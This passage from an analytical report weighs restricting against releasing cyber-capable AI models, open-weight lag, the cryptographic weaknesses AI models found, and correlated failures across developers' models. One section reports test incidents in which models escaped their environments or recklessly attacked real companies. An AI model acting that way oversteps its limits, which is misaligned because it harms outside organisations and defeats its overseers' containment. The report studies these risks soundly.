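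Commey also ran the model on 2,048 combinations of inputs. Release with safeguards was best in 44 percent of them, the defender-first window in 31 percent, controlled access in 18 percent and release with few restrictions in 7 percent. These shares are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose for the inputs. Controlled access was best in 8 percent of combinations when he narrowed the ranges and 32 percent when he widened them.

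Commey calls the inputs illustrative, and nobody has measured the most important ones, which include how long each group takes to find a substitute, how quickly defenders turn access into protection, and how many attackers act only because a model is public. The model also treats a substitute as either adequate or useless, but a real one might be good at finding flaws and poor at exploiting them.

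A further assumption is that adversaries and defenders find their substitutes independently. Commey's two rates would also arise if both groups were waiting for the same rival to release a model openly, at a rate of 0.70, and adversaries could also steal one, at a rate of 0.25. The percentages in the table would stay the same, but the order in which the groups get substitutes would change. When they search independently, defenders get one first 42 percent of the time. If they share the main route, defenders are never first, because an open release reaches everyone who can run the model at the same time and theft supplies only the thief. The two groups then get their substitutes together 74 percent of the time.

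"Sophisticated adversary" is a broad category. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes that developers specify the attackers they have in mind before they test a model. Zhang's six attributes are technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and how long the attacker is prepared to wait. The last matters a great deal here because a six-month delay may stop a gang that wants quick money but hardly affects a weapons programme that plans years ahead.

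### How far behind open models are

The easiest substitute to observe is an open-weight model that performs as well as an earlier closed one. The time between their release dates is the open-weight lag.

The research institute Epoch AI measures the lag with an index that combines many tests of ability. Its *Open-weight models* reports an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months between January and May 2026. Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate for cyber tasks alone was six to seven months. The best open model on those tasks was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI).

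The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) estimate of four to seven months also concerns cyber tasks. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the earlier GLM-5.2 matched a closed model four months older on 70 short tasks and one nearly seven months older on longer simulated attacks. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

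| Measure | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Overall, Epoch AI | October 2025 | about 3 months |
| Overall, Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Cyber, AISI | January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Cyber, AISI | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Cyber, Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

These figures do not show a clear trend. The overall lag grew slightly and AISI's cyber lag shrank, while Epoch AI's cyber estimate comes from different tests. The measured lag also depends on whether the tests are public. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or by accident, so the private results are probably a better guide to how a model will handle an unfamiliar task.

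The lag also differs from the time an attacker has to wait. It starts when a company releases a closed model, which the company may already have had for months. It ends when someone publishes a comparable open model, although an attacker may still need hardware and practice to use it. Even so, every estimate in the table is shorter than the average waits of 13 and 17 months in Commey's baseline. Unless running the open model is a serious obstacle, restriction by the leading companies delays attackers for less time than Commey assumes in that baseline.

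Once a substitute exists, it can be very cheap to use. AISI estimated that, at list prices, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two closed Anthropic models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was much less capable on that test, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with either Anthropic model.

### Kimi K3, copying and theft

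Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, began selling access the same day, and published the weights eleven days later. In between, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model's hacking ability.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 was ahead of GLM-5.2 but far behind the best American models. In a simulated attack on a small company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. In another test, the models had to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The best American models were able to run arbitrary code in about 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none.

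Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. The agencies concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone gave it a way in. The simulation had no defenders and was deliberately built with a path for attackers. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

Neither agency could prevent the release, because Moonshot is a Chinese company. Commey points out that American chip controls may slow the training of future Chinese models but cannot stop a company from publishing one it has already trained. Moonshot's licence is not much of a barrier either, because criminals will ignore its terms. The licence lets anyone use the model internally but requires certain businesses that sell access to it to first reach an agreement with Moonshot, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated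 network attack*.

Hardware is a more effective barrier. A state agency can afford the chips to run so large a model, but a small hospital cannot. Commey worries about this inequality, and publishing the weights does little to reduce it here. The cost also holds back opportunistic attackers, at least until someone makes a smaller version or rents out access without vetting customers.

American companies also unintentionally help others build some of the substitutes for their models through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. This copies much of the stronger model's ability without access to its weights. On September 8, 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA warned that Chinese AI companies were distilling American models on an industrial scale.

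The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also help explain why Kimi K3 is so much weaker at hacking than the American models. A plausible reason is that closed models refuse many hacking requests, which leaves fewer useful answers to copy. If so, safeguards on closed models restrain those models' users and also delay open models with the same skills. Keeping a model from the public altogether would delay them further. The longer lag that Epoch AI found in cyber tasks is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it, since Moonshot may have put less effort into hacking.

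There is less public evidence about theft. *Συναγερμός για την ασφάλεια του Διαδικτύου*, an article on the Greek news site To Thema Online, mentions a Financial Times report of gaps in how OpenAI and Anthropic protect their advanced models from state spies. These gaps are not proof that anyone has exploited them, although a capable spy would try to leave no trace. Commey's argument is strongest for theft, because theft gives a hostile state the model at once while every defender is left waiting.

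If a hostile state already has an equivalent model, withholding the original does not reduce that state's capability and may deprive defenders of a useful tool. Restriction can still be worthwhile if it prevents enough misuse by everyone else.

### Giving defenders a head start

A defender-first window is an attempt to get the benefits of both restriction and release. It works only if the selected defenders finish protecting themselves before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at an average rate of μ (mu) a year and the window lasts τ (tau) years, Commey's formula for the chance of success is

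μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where λ is the adversaries' rate. The baseline value of μ is 2.5, which means that protection takes about five months on average. A one-year window then succeeds 70 percent of the time, a three-month window 42 percent and a two-week window 9 percent. If protection took only a week on average, the two-week window would succeed 85 percent of the time. With slow defenders and fast adversaries, a long window is also of little use. If protection takes two years on average and adversaries find a substitute in three months, even an endless window succeeds only one time in nine.

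The largest trial of restricted access began in April 2026, when Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. According to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*, the founding partners included Microsoft, Google, Amazon's cloud business, Apple and Cisco. The programme later grew to about 200 organisations, including NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency. Within weeks, it had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity.

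Fixing this many flaws would take away many opportunities for attackers. Many of the partners make software that other people use, so one repair can protect millions of customers who never had access to Mythos. A small company with its own neglected software doesn't get this benefit. Commey's model requires two figures that can't be worked out from the number of flaws found: the time from access to working protection, and the share of exposed systems that the partners cover.

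Z.ai tried a shorter restriction with GLM-5.3 in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company had trained the model specifically to find security flaws. Z.ai judged it capable enough to justify delaying the release of the weights for two weeks while selected security partners used it under controlled conditions. The company said its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them of high or critical severity, and offered to scan open-source projects' code. It also acknowledged that it would have no control over the model once the weights were public.

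Z.ai published the weights after the two weeks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". The warning was reasonable, even though OpenAI competes with Z.ai. Two weeks is long enough to send out an urgent fix for a widely used program, but a hospital that has to test every change needs far longer to install it.

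Software fixes can also endanger users who have not yet received them. Open-source projects often publish corrected code before the update reaches users, and anyone who compares the old code with the new can work out what was wrong. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such corrections to the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks required only one click from the victim. A head start could therefore leave users worse off if it ends when the programmers finish the fix rather than when users have the update.

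This also divides people on whether open models help defenders. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says that a system which stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities, answers that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which a hospital cannot do. By Shevlane and Dafoe's conditions, Delangue is right where defenders can adopt a fix quickly and cheaply, and Papadatos is right elsewhere. Slower organisations may need money and technical help during the window more than they need access to the model.

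### The weaknesses in internet cryptography

Developers sometimes have to decide whether to withhold discoveries as well as models. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each had a discovery that affected most people who use the internet.

Modern encryption and digital signatures depend on mathematical problems that are easy to set and extremely hard to solve. A large enough quantum computer could solve some of the older problems, so the US standards institute NIST approved replacement standards in 2024. These post-quantum standards rely on different mathematics, and organisations had begun switching to them, which they expected to take many years.

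By July, AI was finding weaknesses in proposed standards. Anthropic disclosed on July 28 that Mythos Preview had found a serious flaw in HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was considering. The finding cut the estimated effort to break the smallest version by a factor of about 67 million, according to ITWeb, and HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day. No system in use was affected. *Quantum Security & PQC* reports that a separate team had used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to attack HAWK by a different mathematical route.

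In November, Anthropic privately showed several cryptographers another result, about the lattice mathematics behind some of the new standards. Rumours of a devastating breakthrough spread before publication, as Knodel (2026) recounts in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*. A review group of well-known cryptographers then found that the proposed attack would take more computation than known attacks, so it did not threaten the standards in practice.

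The more serious news came on December 2, when the NSA announced that leading AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in current use. It called the discoveries a "significant threat", though the US government added that there was no immediate and widespread danger. Eight large technology companies urged everyone to switch to the new standards as soon as possible. Matthew Prince, the head of one of them, the internet company Cloudflare, said that AI companies had briefed him but that he could not yet give details, according to Gongora's *Digital security*.

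Britain confirmed the next day that the discovery was new and valid. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said that about 70 percent of UK internet traffic already had post-quantum protection (Smout, *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*). The agency kept its timetable, under which the most important services should switch by 2031 and everyone else by 2035. Whitehouse thought this was fast enough to manage the risk, but advised organisations that could move sooner to do so.

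On December 5, OpenAI published a joint statement on its website in which the two companies explained their role. Their researchers had separately found the weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. They did not affect the post-quantum standards and were unrelated to Anthropic's lattice result. Both companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when.

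The companies did not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and began adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop similar attacks. They also brought forward their own switch to the new standards by several years, to the first half of 2027.

### Can such a secret last?

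The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner, argued that week against slowing legitimate research. She said that adversaries would make similar discoveries anyway, and that nobody can assume they will stay in one country or a few laboratories. The joint statement cites her argument and adds that American laboratories are not the only ones.

The events support Goldwasser. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, much as two teams had attacked HAWK by different routes. Other developers will probably have equally strong models before long. They also now know that there is something to find, which is often a large part of solving a problem. Withholding the details of the method does not stop others from rediscovering it.

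Withholding the discovery can still delay attackers. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a hostile developer would take two years on average to repeat it. The chance that the secret survives until the middle of 2027, when OpenAI and Anthropic expect to have switched, would be about 75 percent. It would fall to 13 percent by the start of 2031, the British target for the most important services, and to 1 or 2 percent by 2035. Secrecy would probably protect organisations that switch quickly but not those that use the whole timetable.

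Gongora's colleagues have been offering companies post-quantum technology, and found that the companies accept the threat and agree they must act, but ask whether they can wait a few more years. Secrecy may make this delay worse, because managers who can't see the evidence have a reason to doubt it. A public warning from the NSA partly addresses this problem.

Withholding harms defenders much less here than in Commey's model. A hospital that needs a strong AI to repair its software gets no help while the developer withholds the model. But nobody needs the details of a cryptographic weakness to protect themselves from it, because the replacement standards are already public. In July, the cryptographer Matthew Green had said that there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, since the world was already replacing its old ones (quoted in Willison, 2026). A comparable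 discovery about pathogens might have no such remedy ready.

This protection has two important gaps. Anyone who has recorded encrypted messages can read them later if the old encryption fails, even if the sender has since switched encryption. Outsiders also have to trust the companies and the US government, because they cannot check how serious the weaknesses are or who else knows about them. A government that learns of a flaw first could use it for spying before everyone else has switched.

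### Are open models the main danger?

In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that closed models may deserve more worry than open ones. Alexander expects open models to stay about six months behind the strongest closed ones, so a model capable of taking over the world would appear first at a closed developer. If that developer could align its model, it would have six months to warn people and prepare before an open equivalent arrived. Otherwise, the danger would come from the closed model first.

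Alexander objected to OpenAI's early plan to publish its work because he assumed that advanced AI would be an algorithm that could leak, and that anyone who had it could become a frontier developer. In practice, training takes so much computing power that most people who download a model can use it but cannot build a better one.

The events of 2026 give this view some support. The models that broke into Hugging Face and those that found the weaknesses in cryptography were unreleased, so open models were not the first to show either capability. But open models have begun to appear in real attacks. Axios reported that researchers at the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents behind an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

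Alexander considers misuse the larger danger from open models, but would not campaign to ban them yet. Governments rarely act before a disaster and often overreact afterwards. AI will probably make criminals twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so small disasters should come first and provoke a ban. A superintelligent AI planning a takeover, however, would hide its intentions until it was ready, so Alexander would save political effort for that danger.

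For hacking this is a reasonable bet, since most of the damage can be repaired and attacks are frequent enough to give warning. It is much riskier for biology. Alexander notes that the median death toll in Wikipedia's list of biological attacks by non-state groups is zero, but a median is a poor measure of a danger that lies almost entirely in the rare worst case. Alexander also concedes that attempts are so infrequent, and AI is improving so quickly, that there might be no small attack before a very large one.

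A growing lead for closed models would lengthen Toner's adaptation buffer, but by the time a small disaster persuaded governments to ban open releases, thousands of people might already have downloaded the model responsible.

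## Whether separate developers fail separately

A second developer of advanced AI adds the most protection when its systems keep working after the first developer's have failed. If both developers' models have the same blind spot, the second developer may miss the first one's mistake and then repeat it. Shared weaknesses can also reduce the number of separate chances of disaster, as the earlier calculations showed, but only if they make developers fail at the same time.

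### Models that choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. It used published results from Hugging Face's leaderboard and Stanford's Helm leaderboard.

| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
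| Pairs of wrong answers that matched | 42% | 60% |
| Matches expected if models picked wrong answers at random | 13% | 33% |

The figures for chance differ because Helm's questions have four options, while most of Hugging Face's have ten.

Models from the same company matched more often, but on Helm the difference was only about 2 percentage points after controlling for accuracy. Accuracy mattered much more. Two Helm models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average match an estimated 13 or so points more often than two average ones. Switching to another company's equally accurate model may therefore add less variety than switching to a less accurate one.

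Shared errors also make models poor judges of one another. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the less accurate ones scored too high, because mistakes they shared with the grading model were marked correct. A company that uses a rival's model to check its own could be falsely reassured for the same reason.

However, random guessing is a weak baseline. Many questions have one especially plausible wrong answer, which even models with nothing in common would tend to choose. A mistake in the answer key has a similar effect, since two models that both give the right answer will appear to share an error.

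Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared each pair of models with the other models. If most models that miss a question choose the same wrong answer, a match on that question counts for little. Across 38 models and ten sets of questions, pairs still failed together more often than expected under this stricter standard.

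They also looked for a way to predict which pairs would fail together. They gave every model 100 open-ended prompts and ran the answers through a compression program, which shortens text by finding patterns in it. If C(x) is the compressed length of one model's answer, C(y) that of another's, and C(xy) that of the two joined together, the distance between them is

(C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / the larger of C(x) and C(y)

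The distance is near 0 if each answer contains almost every pattern in the other, and near 1 if the two share almost none. Tieman and Markou then adjusted the distance for how often each character appeared, so that it reflected the order of the text.

On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, shared failure averaged 0.167 among the pairs of models that wrote most alike. It averaged 0.086 among the pairs that wrote most differently, which is about half as much but still above chance. The relationship was weak, with a rank correlation of −0.216 after controlling for ability and similarity of meaning, which corresponds to about 5 percent of the variation.

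Models from different developers also make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers were already known. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. If three forecasters are equally good and their errors have a correlation of 0.77, averaging their forecasts reduces the variance of the error by only 15 percent, compared with 67 percent if the errors were independent.

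The models may have seen some of the answers in training. Spiro flagged 27 percent of the questions because all three models were extremely confident and right, but the correlation was about the same without them. Surprising events are a more serious problem because everyone gets them wrong together. Two forecasters who always said 50 percent would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any bias. Spiro cites much lower correlations among human forecasters, of 0.1 to 0.3, which suggests that surprise is only part of the explanation. All three models are also much less capable than those of late 2026.

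### Why people who never meet make the same mistakes

Software engineers faced this problem decades earlier. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and accepts the majority answer. Swedish railways used two versions around Gothenburg, where signals turned red if the programs disagreed. Such schemes should be very reliable if the versions fail independently.

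In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests. The researchers then ran it on a million random cases and compared its output with that of a thoroughly tested reference program.

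Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99 percent of the time. But two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 expected if the programs failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. Using two universities did not help, since every shared fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both.

Some students had made the same mathematical mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds its numbers. Others forgot one of the two ways three points can lie on a line. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, and did not think ambiguity in the instructions had caused the shared faults.

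Critics blamed the students' methods and argued that a more disciplined process would have prevented most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that a NASA study of 20 programs had also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently, although its teams had followed methods much closer to the critics' own.

They also stressed that they had never called the technique useless. Their programs failed on average 7 times in 10,000, and voting groups of three failed 0.4 times in 10,000. That is a large improvement, but if the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed only about once in a million.

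Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had already explained in 1985 how programs could fail together without any contact between their authors. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies their model to AI systems that write, defend and test software. Let a(x) and b(x) be the chances that two systems fail on case x. Averaged over all cases, the chance that both fail is

average of a × average of b + covariance of a and b

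The covariance is positive if the same cases tend to be hard for both systems. Suppose 10 percent of cases are hard, and each system fails on 50 percent of those and 1 percent of the easy ones. Each then fails on 5.9 percent of all cases. If their failures were independent overall, both would fail on 0.35 percent of cases. If their failures are independent only within the easy and hard groups, both fail on 2.5 percent.

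The covariance can also be negative. If each system has its own 10 percent of hard cases, and those cases are easy for the other system, both fail together only 0.11 percent of the time, less often than if their failures were independent. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller showed in 1989 that requiring teams to use different methods could in principle make the covariance negative.

### The experiment with AI programmers

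In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI in place of the students. They used 69 combinations of five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. On a million random cases, two or more of them failed together 429 times, whereas 115 would be expected if they failed independently.

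Most of the faulty programs made the same mistake of calculating the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. When two programs from different coding tools both had some failures, they often failed on exactly the same cases (87 of 158 pairs).

Voting still helped. Single programs failed 387 times per million on average, and groups of three failed 131 times. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed less than once per million. But 27 of the 48 programs never failed, so anyone who could identify one of them would not have needed a vote.

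A broader test produced a smaller gain. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write solutions to 224 programming-contest problems and counted a solution as reliable only if it passed every test. Voting among five solutions from different models raised reliability from 88 to 91 percent, which was 44 percent of the gain expected if their failures were independent. When all five solutions came from one model, voting achieved only 24 percent of the gain expected from independence.

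Even failures that look different may have a common source. On one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most contained the same basic error: they used overall totals and ignored how the input was arranged. An investigator who compared only the failure patterns would have overestimated how independent the programs were.

Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinctive failures, whereas Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models' errors were more alike. The studies used different tasks and measured similarity differently. Kim and colleagues checked whether two wrong answers were identical, while Nogueira and colleagues checked whether two programs failed the same tests more often than their failure rates would predict. It therefore remains unclear whether developers' models will fail more alike as they improve.

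Pairing AI-written programs with human-written ones was more promising. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, compared programs by 14 models with contest entries that people wrote before such models existed. They counted a pair as failing only if both programs failed on the same case. For two of the three problems, the table shows how many times less often pairs failed than single programs did.

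| Pair | Programs that fail 1 time in 10,000 (first problem) | Programs that fail 1 time in 100,000 (second problem) |
|---|---|---|
| Two human programs | 168 | 212 |
| Two AI programs | 3,345 | 119 |
| One of each | 6,342 | 407 |
| Independent failures | 10,000 | 100,000 |

On the first problem, some groups of mixed pairs did better than they would have if their failures were independent, the possibility Littlewood and Miller had described. On the second, mixed pairs did far worse than independent failures would predict. The estimates are fragile at such low failure rates because a single remaining fault can dominate the result. But they suggest that a check by people, or by software that works on different principles, may catch more than a check by another company's language model.

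### When everyone chooses the best model

Customers can create shared failures by choosing the same system, even if developers offer plenty of variety. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that employers who all adopt the same accurate hiring algorithm can end up worse off overall than if they relied on less accurate but independent judgements. This can happen even though each employer has a good reason to choose the algorithm.

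The same thing could happen with safety. Suppose ten hospitals can either share a model that misses a certain kind of emergency 2 percent of the time or each use a different model that misses it 4 percent of the time. Each hospital does better with the shared model, but there is a 2 percent chance that all ten miss the emergency together. With separate models, that would almost never happen if the models failed independently.

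In a monoculture, someone rejected by one employer may gain nothing by applying to others. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. With 20 employers choosing independently, only 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a language model picked at random from the study's set, about 20 percent got none. Some of that gap is legitimate, because employers who judge well should agree on which applicants are unsuitable.

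Monoculture does not always do much harm on average. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounded the welfare lost to monoculture in one model of a hiring market and concluded that it does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in that setting. This is less reassuring about catastrophes, where the danger is that everyone fails at once, than about hiring, where another candidate fills the job.

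### The break-ins during tests

Accidents in 2026 provide evidence from outside the laboratory. In July, experimental OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. Over the next two months, three more developers disclosed or confirmed that models under test had entered real organisations' systems.

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July 30 and September 9, and reviewed them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The Claude models involved were taking cybersecurity tests that their instructions described as simulations, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. UK government testers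 separately reported another incident.

CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Both developers confirmed the intrusions.

In every case, a test that should have been harmless reached outsiders, and a capable model continued an attack after leaving its intended environment. The cases differed in the number of victims and in how the models got out. OpenAI's models escaped from their environment, whereas a configuration mistake had already opened Anthropic's environment to the internet.

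These look like separate accidents with a similar underlying weakness. No single fault affected all four companies at once, and no company's accident caused another's. Each developer that ran such tests created its own risk of an intrusion, as the argument for having few holders predicts. But all four had relied on barriers that failed, so a second developer's habits would have offered little protection against the first one's mistake.

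The timing also suggests a common influence. If each company had such an accident at random about once every two years, the chance that all four would have one in a given three months would be about 1 in 5,000. Perhaps their models all became good enough at hacking at around the same time. Or the first disclosure may have prompted other companies to search their records, in which case the announcements came closer together than the accidents did. Such a warning is a benefit of having several developers, provided that people can survive the first accident.

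### Shared suppliers

Developers with very different models may still depend on the same chips, cloud companies and software, so a single failure could affect them all. A chip shortage would mostly delay new models and leave existing ones running. A cloud outage would stop existing models immediately, though usually for hours or days. Faulty or malicious software could do more lasting damage, because developers might build it into their models or security systems before anyone noticed.

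On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Spare computers that had received the same update were no help. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. The crashes disrupted transport, police and hospital systems in the United States, according to a Guardian report that Nogueira and colleagues cite.

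*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), by two economists at the US Federal Reserve, models the same danger for AI agents. It treats a flaw in a shared model as a common shock, which adding more agents does not reduce. If there is a 1 percent chance each year of a bad update that disables 30 percent of the agents running on a model, both percentages are the same for a million agents as for a thousand.

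Sharing a model also attracts attackers. Finding a flaw may take as much effort whether one bank uses the model or many do, but the reward grows with each bank. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that societies must limit their dependence on any one model in advance, because monitoring cannot remove the shared risk. That conclusion relies partly on an assumption that no review can intercept an irreversible action, and the numbers they use are illustrative.

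Existing standards can miss this kind of shared dependence. Ghanem notes that IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for checking systems and software, covers technical, managerial and financial independence. Two companies can meet all three conditions and still train on the same public data or build on the same model.

Ghanem therefore proposes measuring independence directly. Testers would compare how often a checker misses a builder's own flaws with how often it misses flaws from an unrelated source. A ratio of 1 indicates independence. In the earlier example of two companies whose tests miss 10 percent and 30 percent of dangerous flaws, a ratio of 1 means that 3 percent of the flaws get past both. A ratio of 3 raises that to 9 percent, because the second company then catches only a tenth of what the first one missed.

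### From wrong answers to catastrophes

Choosing the wrong answer to a history question does not show that a model would help a terrorist or escape from a data centre. Shared test errors are most relevant to dangers that arise from what models learn, such as a flaw that several companies' models all overlook when they examine one another. They are of little use for judging the risk of theft, which depends on each company's guards and networks, or of an executive misusing a model.

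Even for flaws in the models themselves, the tests could overstate or understate how much rare, dangerous failures overlap. Developers train their models on much of the same public text, which may make ordinary mistakes more alike than dangerous ones. Or unusual situations may expose shared weaknesses that routine questions do not. Nogueira and colleagues found that failures overlapped more on extreme inputs than on typical ones, which is some evidence for the second possibility.

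Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that separate programs fail independently when failures must be extremely rare. To be 95 percent confident that two AI systems have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing together each year, testers would need about 30,000 years of operation without a joint failure. Running many copies at once would shorten the wait, but it would cover only the conditions testers had thought to include.

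### Variety within one company

Even if separate companies do not guarantee variety, a single company might create it on purpose, a possibility Bostrom raised. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies a simple mathematical version of this idea, in which a developer tries to use one set of data to train several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same case.

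Whether models fail together depends on why they fail. Training involves random choices, and if a model fails because of an unlucky one, training again with new choices may fix it. Under certain conditions, the chance that every model fails then shrinks exponentially as the developer adds models. But if the data contain no example of some rare case, every model may fail on it, and only more data will help. For example, if a rare case makes up one in a thousand cases, a sample of a thousand has a 37 percent chance of containing no examples of it. Reducing that chance to 1 percent takes a sample of about 4,600.

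These results are for programs that sort cases into two classes, which are much simpler than language models. They still suggest why rival companies that train models on the same public text might share gaps that a single company with varied data could avoid. A single company could also combine language models with human reviewers and conventional software. But one theft, government order or decision by its leaders could affect all its systems, while a second company might escape it.

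Customers and regulators who want a real backup could choose one mainly by measuring how much its failures overlap with the main system's, and give less weight to which company made it. They would have to measure again whenever either developer updated its model. In Nogueira and colleagues' study, groups of three solutions drawn from different models achieved 44 percent of the possible gain on average, while groups drawn from the least similar pair of models achieved 59 percent.
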